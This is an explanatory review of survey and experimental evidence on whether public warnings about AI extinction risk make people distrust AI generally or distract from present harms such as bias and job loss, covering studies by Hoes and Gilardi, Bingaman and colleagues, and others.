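# Do warnings about AI extinction risk make people distrust AI in general? The survey evidence

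## What would show that extinction warnings breed general distrust of AI?

Existential-risk messaging means public warnings that advanced AI could cause human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Scientists, campaigners and the heads of several AI companies have issued them. Many of the warnings concern superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. Critics worry that people who hear them will also think worse of today's AI tools, such as software that reads X-rays or translates menus. Survey researchers have begun to test this, mostly in the United States.

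The best-known example is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award in computing, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The organizers wanted the public to hear the warning, and Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that people deserved to know the stakes, as Vincent reported in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*. They kept the statement short because people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and a succinct statement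 might open up discussion, according to a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

The sentence contains no request to stop building AI and no mention of any product in use. In the same release, the Center for AI Safety wrote that the harms people already feel from AI also need attention. So if readers became hostile to AI as a whole, they would be going well beyond what the signatories had asked for. A change in attitude toward something the message was not about is called spillover.

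People who want to stop superintelligence have good reason to care whether extinction warnings also make people distrust other kinds of AI. Some want a legal prohibition, as *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) proposes. Others also hope for a taboo that would make building superintelligence unthinkable or shameful whatever the law says. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, cites human cloning as the precedent, saying that scientists and the public found it disgusting, a stigma formed, and a ban followed. But Tegmark also says that most people want AI tools they can control, for curing cancer or eliminating traffic accidents. His hope therefore depends on the stigma applying only to superintelligence. If warnings made people distrust medical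 AI as well, the campaign would damage support for the alternative it offers.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng fears that AI will be broadly stigmatized. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he compares AI with nuclear power. He argues that overblown fear stifled the construction of nuclear plants and led to millions of premature deaths from dirtier energy. In an earlier letter in The Batch, *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, he blamed extinction claims in particular for scaring young people away from the field. By the time of the later piece, though, he thought the extinction message had largely failed with the public and that messages about warfare, the environment, jobs and children worked better.

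Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), published in September just after an Anthropic researcher had quit with a public warning, described AI labs in "full panic" about public opinion. It also noted that the backlash had until then centered on lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centers. To show that extinction warnings make people hostile to AI, a study would therefore have to separate their effect from that of these other grievances.

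### Four things a warning might do

Suppose researchers show an extinction warning to a randomly chosen half of their respondents, then ask everyone the same questions. They could look for four patterns in the answers.

- The warning raises opposition to all AI. Respondents who read it would be less favorable than the rest toward things it never mentioned, such as AI in hospitals, or toward AI development as a whole. A jump in fear of superintelligence would not be enough.
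- The warning displaces concern about immediate harms, meaning damage AI is doing now or could do soon, such as bias, misinformation, job loss and surveillance. This is the distraction hypothesis. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, makes a complaint of this sort: AI is already causing harm, and constant focus on the end of the world has made the situation worse. Support for the hypothesis would be lower ratings of immediate harms among the people who read the warning.
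- The warning adds to concern about immediate harms. Respondents who read it would rate bias or job loss as more likely or more serious than the rest do, perhaps because AI in general now seems more dangerous to them.
- The warning changes views of extreme risk only. Ratings of extinction risk would rise and everything else would stay where it was.

A warning could make people both more worried about deepfakes and less willing to see AI in hospitals. But someone may worry more about deepfakes and still want software that finds tumors, so added concern alone doesn't show general opposition to AI.

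The form of the question matters most for the distraction hypothesis. If respondents rank ten dangers and extinction moves up, another danger must move down, even if nobody has become less worried about it. Asking respondents to rate each danger separately avoids this problem. Rankings are still useful if the concern is about priorities, such as which problem legislators take up first.

### What counts as distrust

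People use "distrust of AI" to mean at least five different things, and a survey may measure only one or two of them. Perceived risk is how likely or how bad a respondent thinks AI's harms will be. Trust in companies concerns the firms that build AI. Support for development is whether the respondent wants that work to continue, and support for regulation is whether they want rules for it. Willingness to use AI is about behavior, although most surveys can only ask people about it.

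General distrust is a negative view of AI as a whole, which people show by opposing its development, reporting low trust in it or refusing to use it. People who think AI is very risky or feel contempt for the companies may come to distrust AI in general, but many don't. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey of 47 countries in which 66% of people used AI regularly and on purpose, but only 46% were willing to trust it. In the same survey, 68% were optimistic about AI and 61% were worried, so at least 29% were both.

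Americans' answers also differ depending on whether they are asked about using AI or about the companies that make it. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) gives the main figures: 49% used chatbots, 40% thought AI would hurt society and 59% distrusted the companies. Asking only about use or only about the companies would have missed this difference. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reports unfavorable views of AI companies and their leaders, but many Americans say they use AI regularly, including for questions about their health.

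Support for regulation is the easiest of the five to misread. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI in October 2026 and 12% wanted less. In the same poll, 46% had a favorable view of AI and 45% an unfavorable one, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026). Even if everyone with an unfavorable view wanted more regulation, about a fifth of the public wanted it without viewing AI unfavorably. AI's heaviest users and strongest supporters also wanted more regulation.

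People can want AI to be regulated without opposing it. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), a survey of 3,513 UK residents, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. A warning that increases support for regulation therefore does not necessarily increase distrust. Similarly, someone can favor a ban on superintelligence and welcome every other kind of AI. Support for slowing all AI development is harder to classify. It is closer to general opposition because it covers even harmless uses, but someone can want slower development and still want the technology.

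*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) separates different attitudes toward AI better than most studies do. It analyzes a 2023 survey of 1,099 US adults with separate questions on trust in AI companies, trust in chatbots and other systems, support for slowing development, and support for banning certain advanced kinds of AI.

### Tracing an opinion to a warning

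Researchers have to measure the right attitude and also show that the warning changed it. The best tool for showing this is a framing experiment, in which researchers give people different messages at random and then ask them all the same questions. In an invented example, 1,000 of 2,000 adults are randomly chosen to read an extinction warning, and the other 1,000 read about a new railway bridge. Everyone then rates their support for AI development from 1 to 7. The people who read the warning average 4.0, and those who read about the bridge average 4.3.

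The bridge readers are the control group, which gets a neutral message or none and serves as the baseline. Because respondents were assigned at random, the groups should be alike in age, politics and everything else, apart from chance differences. The researchers can therefore conclude that what people read caused the gap. They cannot be sure that the word "extinction" caused it, because any gloomy article about AI might have had the same effect. To test that, they would need another group that reads about a different AI danger. They also don't know how long the drop lasts. Outside the experiment, people choose their own news and hear opposing arguments, and an effect that builds up over years of repetition would not appear in a ten-minute questionnaire.

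The 0.3-point gap is the effect size. Because studies use different scales, researchers often restate it in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual answers spread around their average. If the standard deviation here is 1.5 points, the effect is 0.3 divided by 1.5, or 0.2 standard deviations. This is a modest shift, and the two groups' answers would still mostly overlap.

A different sample of 2,000 people would give a slightly different gap. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. If researchers ran the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. With 1,000 people in each group, the interval for the drop runs from about 0.17 to 0.43 points. It excludes zero, so luck is an unlikely explanation. With 100 people in each group, the same gap would have an interval from about −0.12 to 0.72, which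 is consistent with no drop or with one more than twice as large as the one observed. A small study with no significant result on medical AI may therefore have missed a real effect, so it can't by itself show that warnings change views of extreme risk only.

Surveys with many questions can also produce significant results by chance. Researchers usually call a result significant if its P value is below 0.05, meaning that a gap at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time if the warning had no effect. If a survey asks 20 independent questions about a warning that has no effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one will give a significant result. Researchers can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows. After this correction, a result may no longer be significant. For example, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract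 from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports that one P value from its headline experiments rose from 0.03 to 0.37.

A before-and-after survey usually has no control group, so it can show that people's answers changed but gives only weak evidence of why. Suppose 60% of 400 people say they would let AI software check their X-rays, and the share falls to 52% after they all watch a film about extinction risk. The film may have caused the drop, but some viewers may have guessed which answer the researcher was hoping for, or a story about a botched diagnosis may have been in the news that day. The researcher could solve much of this problem by randomly assigning some people to answer the same questions twice without seeing the film.

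Repeated national polls ask a new sample the same question at intervals. They can show that trust in AI has changed, but not how much of the change came from warnings rather than other events, such as layoffs or a deepfake scandal. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, the share of adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was 52% again in 2026. The extinction statement was published in 2023, but much of ChatGPT's spread to the general public also happened that year. Unlike a short experiment, though, such polls can capture the combined effect of years of warnings, counterarguments and actual products.

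Correlation within one poll is the weakest evidence about cause. Suppose 70% of respondents who fear extinction would refuse an AI doctor, compared with 40% of the others. Fear may have led them to refuse, but it is just as possible that people who already disliked AI more readily believed it could cause extinction, or that suspicion of large companies explains both answers. Bullock and colleagues found that each additional standard deviation of perceived risk was associated with 0.59 standard deviations more support for bans on advanced AI, after adjusting for trust and demographics. That is a strong association, but their measure of perceived risk averages one question about extinction with three about harm to the respondent, to people in the USA and to future generations, so it does not isolate fear of extinction. A single survey also cannot show whether anyone's fear came from a warning.

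## Do extinction warnings draw concern away from present harms?

The distraction hypothesis spread in mid-2023, in the weeks after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a Nature editorial from that June, argues that doomsday talk does harm in two ways. Talk of an all-powerful machine spurs countries to compete for it, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation about AI's risks, leaving other communities little say.

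Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The present harms they list are wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that subjects workers to wage theft. They accuse AI companies of publishing reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios" and urge regulators and the public not to be misled. Bender repeated the charge to the BBC in May 2026, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

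Critics differ on whose attention they think extinction warnings divert. Hanna and Bender worry mostly about regulators, while the academic ethicists in University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* worry about the public. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, has said that minimizing existing harms "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". *Attention on existential risk from AI* (Grunewald, 2023) collects her remark and eight similar ones from the summer and fall of 2023. A survey experiment can test whether warnings change what ordinary people worry about, but not whether they change what lawmakers work on or what foundations fund.

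The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price answered the Nature editorial in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). He starts from the risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price treats that as a crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI that threatens the whole species. He argues that anyone who dismisses the danger must therefore be extremely sure it is negligible, and he thinks Nature's editors could not have been that sure when leading AI scientists disagreed with them. On whether extinction warnings distract from present harms, he asks why people shouldn't care about both, since regulation has to deal with both. He grants that time and money are finite but takes this as a reason for the two camps to work together.

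Price is arguing about what people should attend to, though, while the distraction hypothesis is about what they actually attend to. If legislators dropped a bill on biased hiring software to hold hearings on superintelligence, Price could say they were right to do so, but the critics would still be right that one issue had displaced the other. Critics who consider the danger imaginary would also disagree that the hearings were worth losing the bill. Grunewald came to think that the real disagreement is over how likely extinction is, and that if the two sides agreed on that, they would have little left to argue about regarding distraction.

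Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, dispute the factual claim that extinction talk distracts from present harms. In their reconstruction, the claim rests on four effects: extinction talk increases hype and investment, helps executives dominate policy debates while they push for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. They find little evidence that extinction talk causes any of the four. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and executives dominated policy debates in other industries long before people worried about superintelligence. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

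They also reject the last step, because attention to one danger need not reduce attention to another. They concede some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias might work hard to remove prejudice from training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which itself warns about superintelligence. Most of their evidence consists of individual cases, so it shows that the critics have not proved their claim, but not that the claim is false.

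### Three experiments with news headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the most direct test of the claim about ordinary people. They preregistered their experiments, recording their hypotheses and plans beforehand. Study 1 began on 1 February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, Study 2 on 21 May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 on 13 June with 4,800 Americans. All the participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research, and nobody took part twice.

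Participants in three of the four groups read five headlines, each with a short lead text. One group read about AI as an existential threat, another about immediate harms and a third about AI's benefits. The control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines and lead texts would differ in topic but not in writing style.

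Everyone then rated possible outcomes of AI. In Study 1, they rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each one. Hoes and Gilardi call this measure capability, but they came to suspect that people were confusing an outcome's probability with its importance. In Study 2 they therefore asked separately how likely the outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it occurred. Study 3 used all three measures. Participants in the first two studies rated one randomly chosen statement of each type (existential, immediate and beneficial), while those in Study 3 rated them all.

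The extinction headlines slightly increased readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a 5-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. On the 10-point scale in Study 3, the increase was 0.31 and was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. People initially rated immediate harms well above existential ones on both capability and likelihood, and they still rated them higher regardless of what they had read.

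The effects of the same headlines on ratings of immediate harms are less tidy.

| Measure | Study | Scale | Change in rating | P | P after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
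| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts. In Study 1, the rise for immediate harms was almost two-thirds as large as the rise for existential ones. But people may not have become more worried about bias or job loss. Someone who has just read that AI could overpower humanity may conclude that AI is powerful, and so rate it as more capable of nearly anything.

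The exception is the impact rating in Study 2. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms, if they occurred, 0.42 points lower on a 10-point scale. One might expect this if the warnings were a distraction, since a biased hiring decision seems less serious next to the end of humanity. The corrected P value of 0.051 misses the usual threshold of 0.05 by too little to matter, and the result deserves to be taken seriously.

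Study 3 did not reproduce it. The estimate there was a rise of 0.11 points with a P value of 0.45, which is enough to calculate roughly how much distraction remains possible. That P value puts the estimate about 0.755 standard errors from zero, so the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is 0.11 divided by 0.755, or about 0.146. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.29 points, in each direction, so it runs from about −0.18 to 0.40.

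Study 3 is therefore compatible with no effect, a moderate increase in concern about immediate harms, or a fall of up to 0.18 points. A fall of 0.18 points would result if 18 in every 100 readers rated immediate harms one point lower and the rest didn't change their answers. That would be a small loss, but more than half the size of the increase in ratings of existential harm, which the warnings raised by only about 0.3 points on a scale of the same length.

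The results of the two studies also differ by more than chance easily explains. By the same calculation, the standard error in Study 2 is at most 0.15. If the true effect were the same in both studies, a gap as large as 0.53 points would occur about 1% of the time or less. Perhaps British respondents reacted differently, or perhaps people in Study 3 treated the harms more evenly because they rated every statement. A simple average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.15 points, with an interval of roughly −0.36 to 0.05. Averaging studies that differ this much is crude, but the combined evidence on perceived impact slightly supports the idea that extinction warnings distract from present harms.

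Hoes and Gilardi's title, which says that existential risk narratives "do not distract", thus claims a little more than their results support. Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*: talk about distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to the problems AI is causing now. The experiments support that version well. They are strong evidence against any large, reliable drop in concern after a few warnings, and they show no drop at all on likelihood and capability.

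### Where a distraction effect could hide

The control group read nothing, so the people who saw extinction headlines differed from it both in having read about extinction and in having read five news items about AI. Any news about AI might raise ratings of what AI can do. If it does, and the extinction content lowers concern about immediate harms by the same amount, the two effects would cancel out and the comparison with the control group would show no difference. Placebo headlines about AI that mentioned no danger would have helped to separate the two effects.

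Participants also saw the headlines only once, and the headlines didn't displace other stories. In a newspaper, an article about superintelligence may take the place of one about a wrongful arrest, so readers may never learn of the arrest and become concerned. The experiments tested whether a warning weakens concern that people already have, but could not test whether years of such coverage keep new concern from forming. Many participants had probably already seen extinction warnings in the news by February 2024, so they may not have learned much from five more headlines.

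The Prolific samples were balanced for gender and ideology, but they were not random samples of the public. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair, though other people, such as those who follow no technology news, might react differently.

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and correcting for so many tests increases the chance of missing real effects. The correction therefore makes it easier to conclude that warnings don't distract people from present harms, so the uncorrected estimates and their intervals are a stricter test of that claim.

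Separate ratings also don't show which dangers people would put first, since participants could give every danger a 9 out of 10. Even specialists can order risks differently by severity and by priority. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it came 20th of 24 risks by severity but 8th when the experts picked the three areas that concerned them most. Some of that difference may come from who answered, since experts rated severity only in their own fields but chose their top three from the whole list. Still, a warning could change which problems people want solved first without changing any of their ratings. Hoes and Gilardi included ranking tasks in their first two studies, but their main results concern the ratings.

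Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of Hoes and Gilardi's study by late 2026. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a September review, still relies on it when discussing the effect on individuals. The review treats their finding as evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis and calls the wider question contested.

### Do worries about AI compete?

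The distraction hypothesis is based on a psychological theory called the finite pool of worry. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) define it as the theory that people have limited emotional resources, so when they worry more about one threat they worry less about others. The COVID-19 pandemic made it possible to test this because it suddenly gave people a large new worry unrelated to their existing ones. Sisco and colleagues found that as attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. They concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but found limited evidence for a finite pool of worry.

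An early poster of the same research, Sisco (2020), drew on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. When Twitter users talked more about COVID-19, they talked less about climate change and terrorism but more about the economy and unemployment, which were related subjects because the pandemic was damaging the economy. By analogy, an extinction warning might draw attention toward other dangers of AI, because they come from the same technology, and away from unrelated subjects. The analogy depends on whether people see extinction and biased software as one subject, which is an open question.

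Not everyone reads the pandemic evidence this way. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* found that, from 2019 to 2021, there were fewer tweets about climate change on days and in years with more COVID-19 cases and deaths, even though Twitter had more daily users in the later years. It presents this as support for a finite pool of worry. But people can stop posting about a problem and still worry about it, so tweets are better evidence about attention than about worry. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* makes the same distinction and notes that survey research appears to favor limited attention over limited worry.

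The distraction hypothesis is about what people talk about and act on, and the pandemic studies did find displacement there. Hoes and Gilardi instead asked people how likely and how serious various harms were, which is closer to worry. If AI follows the same pattern as the pandemic, displacement is least likely to show up in worry.

Ordinary surveys suggest that people who worry about one of AI's present harms tend to worry about others too. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) analyzed a Pew Research Center survey from August 2024, in which 5,255 US adults rated their concern about six things: biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, loss of human connection and loss of jobs. Every pair of concerns was positively associated, with a Cramér's V between 0.33 and 0.45 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1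 (perfect association).

Rafe and colleagues also sorted respondents into four groups by their pattern of answers. The largest, with 43% of respondents, mostly answered "very concerned" to all six questions. Another 18% mostly answered "somewhat concerned" to all six, and 29% were more concerned than both of those groups. The remaining 11% gave scattered answers and were the most excited about AI. So the groups differed mainly in how much they worried, and no group consisted of people who worried about jobs but not about deepfakes. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) supports this with a US survey in which eight concerns, ranging from scam calls to a robot recommending cancer treatment, formed a single scale with a reliability of 0.87, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent answers.

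One result from Rafe and colleagues shows why such correlations are weak evidence of cause. Respondents who worried more about AI also rated speeding, drunk driving and other road dangers in their communities as worse problems. Worrying about AI doesn't make people think worse of local drivers, so it is more likely that some people worry more about everything or tend to choose the strong end of any scale. They would report high concern about many AI harms even if no worry caused another. A general tendency to worry could even hide competition between concerns, since an anxious person might worry a little less about bias after reading about extinction and still worry about it more than most people do.

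The Pew questions did not cover extinction either. Hoes and Gilardi did ask about both existential risks and immediate ones, such as deepfakes and lost jobs. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people answer in similar ways, put the two kinds of risk in separate groups, so people evidently distinguish between them. Separate groups can still be positively correlated, so this result doesn't show whether the two worries reinforce each other.

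### Lawmakers' time and funders' money

Displacement is much more plausible in legislatures and foundations, which have limited time and money, than among individuals, who can have any number of worries. Rating scales would not detect it, because the public might remain just as worried about biased software while a committee spent its year on superintelligence. In a Noema essay that Grunewald quotes, Blake Richards and colleagues describe how this could happen: institutions have finite attention, and people take cues from one another about where to direct it, so the whole discussion converges on a few subjects.

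Grunewald looked for signs that the 2023 extinction warnings drew concern away from present harms in the months that followed, and mostly found none. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and electoral interference. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, after a 2021 grant of $0.57 million over five years. Grants can take many months to arrange, though, so the August 2023 grant is weak evidence of how the warnings affected funders.

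Evidence from Google searches is mixed. Grunewald estimated how searches about existential risk related to searches about other AI topics, controlling for general interest in AI. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League were 0.3 standard deviations higher and searches for copyright were 0.3 lower. Most of the other topics showed no clear change. Grunewald acknowledges that the method can't rule out other causes. He also discloses that he works in AI governance and is closer to the people who worry about extinction than to their critics.

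His best example of displacement is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one dealt with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organizers said they weren't belittling misinformation or bias, which they thought existing international processes and national governments could handle better. That may be a good reason, but they still chose to give present harms less of the limited time for discussing risks.

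Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports that policymakers had moved away from existential risk by the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025. It supports the change because resources are limited and more urgent risks should take most of policymakers' time. If extinction warnings did push present harms down the international agenda in 2023, the effect lasted no more than about 15 months.

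If an extinction warning made AI a bigger political issue, every danger AI poses could get more hearing time, at the expense of some other subject. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that the public ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment in surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that extinction warnings can make AI a bigger issue, since existential risk came last among the themes they tested. To settle the question, researchers would have to count hearings, bills and grants on each kind of harm over several years and compare countries where extinction warnings got a lot of coverage with countries where they got little.

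## Do extinction warnings lower support for AI as a whole?

An extinction warning could turn people against AI as a whole without changing how much they worry about bias and lost jobs. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) is one of the oldest and most direct tests of this. It surveyed Americans in March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out. Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa were then among the most familiar kinds of AI, so the results come from a public with far less experience of the technology than people have now.

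### A one-sentence warning in 2020

NORC surveyed 1,936 adults from a nationally representative panel. Everyone first read a short definition of AI. About a quarter, chosen at random, read nothing more and served as the control group. Another quarter read that some people say AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". Another group read a positive sentence about AI making people safer and solving many of the world's problems, and the rest read both sentences.

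Bingaman and colleagues paired each of these four texts with each of four picture options, which made 16 groups. Some people saw no picture, some saw an Amazon Echo Dot and the Siri logo, some saw two household robots, and the rest saw two menacing AIs from films (a Terminator with the Skynet logo, and Ultron from the Avengers series).

People then said how strongly they supported or opposed developing AI, spending public money on AI research, and "banning artificial intelligence altogether". Bingaman and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 4, reversed the scores for the ban question so that higher scores always meant more support for AI, and averaged the three. The average comes close to measuring general distrust because all three questions are about AI as a whole, but it doesn't measure whether people trust AI systems or would use them.

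The people who read the warning averaged 2.41 and those who read no message averaged 2.50, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those who read the positive sentence averaged 2.59, significantly higher than those who read the warning. Bingaman and colleagues put that difference at 0.17 standard deviations, which is small.

The most important comparison here is between people who saw the warning and people who saw no message. The published figures give a standard deviation of 0.93 for both groups, which contained 490 and 469 people. The difference in support therefore has a standard error of about 0.06 points and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.21 to 0.03. The warning may have had no effect, or it may have lowered support by 0.21 points, which is what would happen if one reader in five moved one step toward opposition on all three questions. With groups of this size,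 researchers would detect a true drop of 0.1 points less than half the time, so the survey is weak evidence against a drop that small.

Outside experiments, people who hear that AI could end humanity usually also hear that it could cure diseases. The group that read both sentences averaged 2.55, slightly above the group that read nothing and 0.14 points above the group that read only the warning. The uncorrected 95% interval for the 0.14-point gap is 0.03 to 0.25, but the gap was not significant after Bingaman and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. The optimistic sentence may have offset the effect of the warning.

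Average support ranged from 2.22 among people who read the warning and saw the film villains to 2.70 among those who read the positive sentence and saw the Echo Dot and Siri logo. The pictures had no significant effect by themselves, so the villains seem to have mattered only when the text gave people a reason to take them seriously. But 2.22 probably exaggerates the effect, because it is the lowest of 16 averages. If the texts and pictures had made no difference, the lowest average would still have been about 2.37 by chance. The overall test for an interaction between text and pictures was significant, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

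The warning mentioned "many dangers" and disrupted lives as well as the end of humanity, so nobody can attribute its effect to extinction alone. It was also only one sentence long, and Bingaman and colleagues suggest that a news story or repeated exposure might have a stronger effect.

### General attitudes in the headline experiments

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which people read five headlines about extinction, could have provided a more recent answer. Besides asking about existential and immediate harms, Hoes and Gilardi measured more general attitudes. Study 1 recorded whether participants supported a petition for responsible AI development and whether they signed a petition. Study 2 added questions about feelings toward AI, its perceived power and support for AI governance.

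Their article reports no results for any of these questions. It includes a graph of how people in each group of Study 3 rated AI's benefits, but does not report whether the extinction headlines changed those ratings. It reports only that people rated benefits as more likely than existential harms and had a balanced view of benefits and immediate risks. These findings compare different outcomes of AI, and would be true even if the headlines had made everyone somewhat less optimistic.

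The answers would have to come from the article's appendix or from the data, which Hoes and Gilardi deposited in Harvard Dataverse, a public archive. The question about feelings would be the most useful. Study 2 had 3,000 participants, and if the four groups were equal in size, a comparison between the extinction headlines and the control group would have a margin of error of about 0.1 standard deviations, compared with about 0.13 in the 2020 survey. The petition and governance questions would be less useful, because wanting rules for AI isn't the same as distrusting it.

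### Articles, videos and a Harvard lecture

Other researchers have given people much more than a sentence or a few headlines, but most measured belief in the danger rather than attitudes to AI in general. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that wants the public to know more about such dangers, did one such study in December 2022. According to its *Paper Summary* (2023), Alexia Georgiadis ran ten surveys, each with 50 American or Dutch adults. Every participant read or watched a media item about the danger, such as a Vox article or a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's fears.

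Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% before the item to 20.3% after it. Both times, they also listed three events that might cause human extinction, and about 40% added AI or moved it higher the second time. But someone who has just watched a video about dangerous AI is likely to think of AI when asked that question. Georgiadis also counted every rise as an effect and every fall as no effect, so random changes in people's answers would have inflated the 40%, and there was no control group to show by how much.

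The group repeated the exercise in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven items, and added a question about concern. The Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news* reports that average concern about extinction rose after every item, by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale. An article in Time by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI will kill everyone, raised the average extinction estimate by 11 percentage points, the most of any item.

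On 11 March 2026, a Harvard audience of about 180 people attended a public event with Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. The event lasted about an hour. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end.

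*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of the 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity, if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54 of the 89) gave the same answer both times. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority had little room to grow, rising from 93% to 96%.

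People who knew little about the subject changed their minds most. Among the 15 who had previously heard "a little" about it, the average estimate rose by 12 percentage points and nobody's fell. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, it rose by 3 points. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and the other eight kept theirs. These groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't just catching up. An argument plausibly has more effect on people who haven't heard it before. If that holds for the general public, each new round of warnings will persuade fewer people as the arguments become familiar.

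The audience was far from typical, though. They had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and even beforehand their median estimate was about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Some may also have felt they ought to give a higher number after listening to Soares, who co-wrote the study. As in the Observatory's research, there was no comparison group that answered the questions twice without hearing the argument.

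Neither group of researchers measured how much the warnings changed trust in AI, willingness to use it or overall support for developing it. They found a stronger belief in the danger, which isn't the same as distrust of AI.

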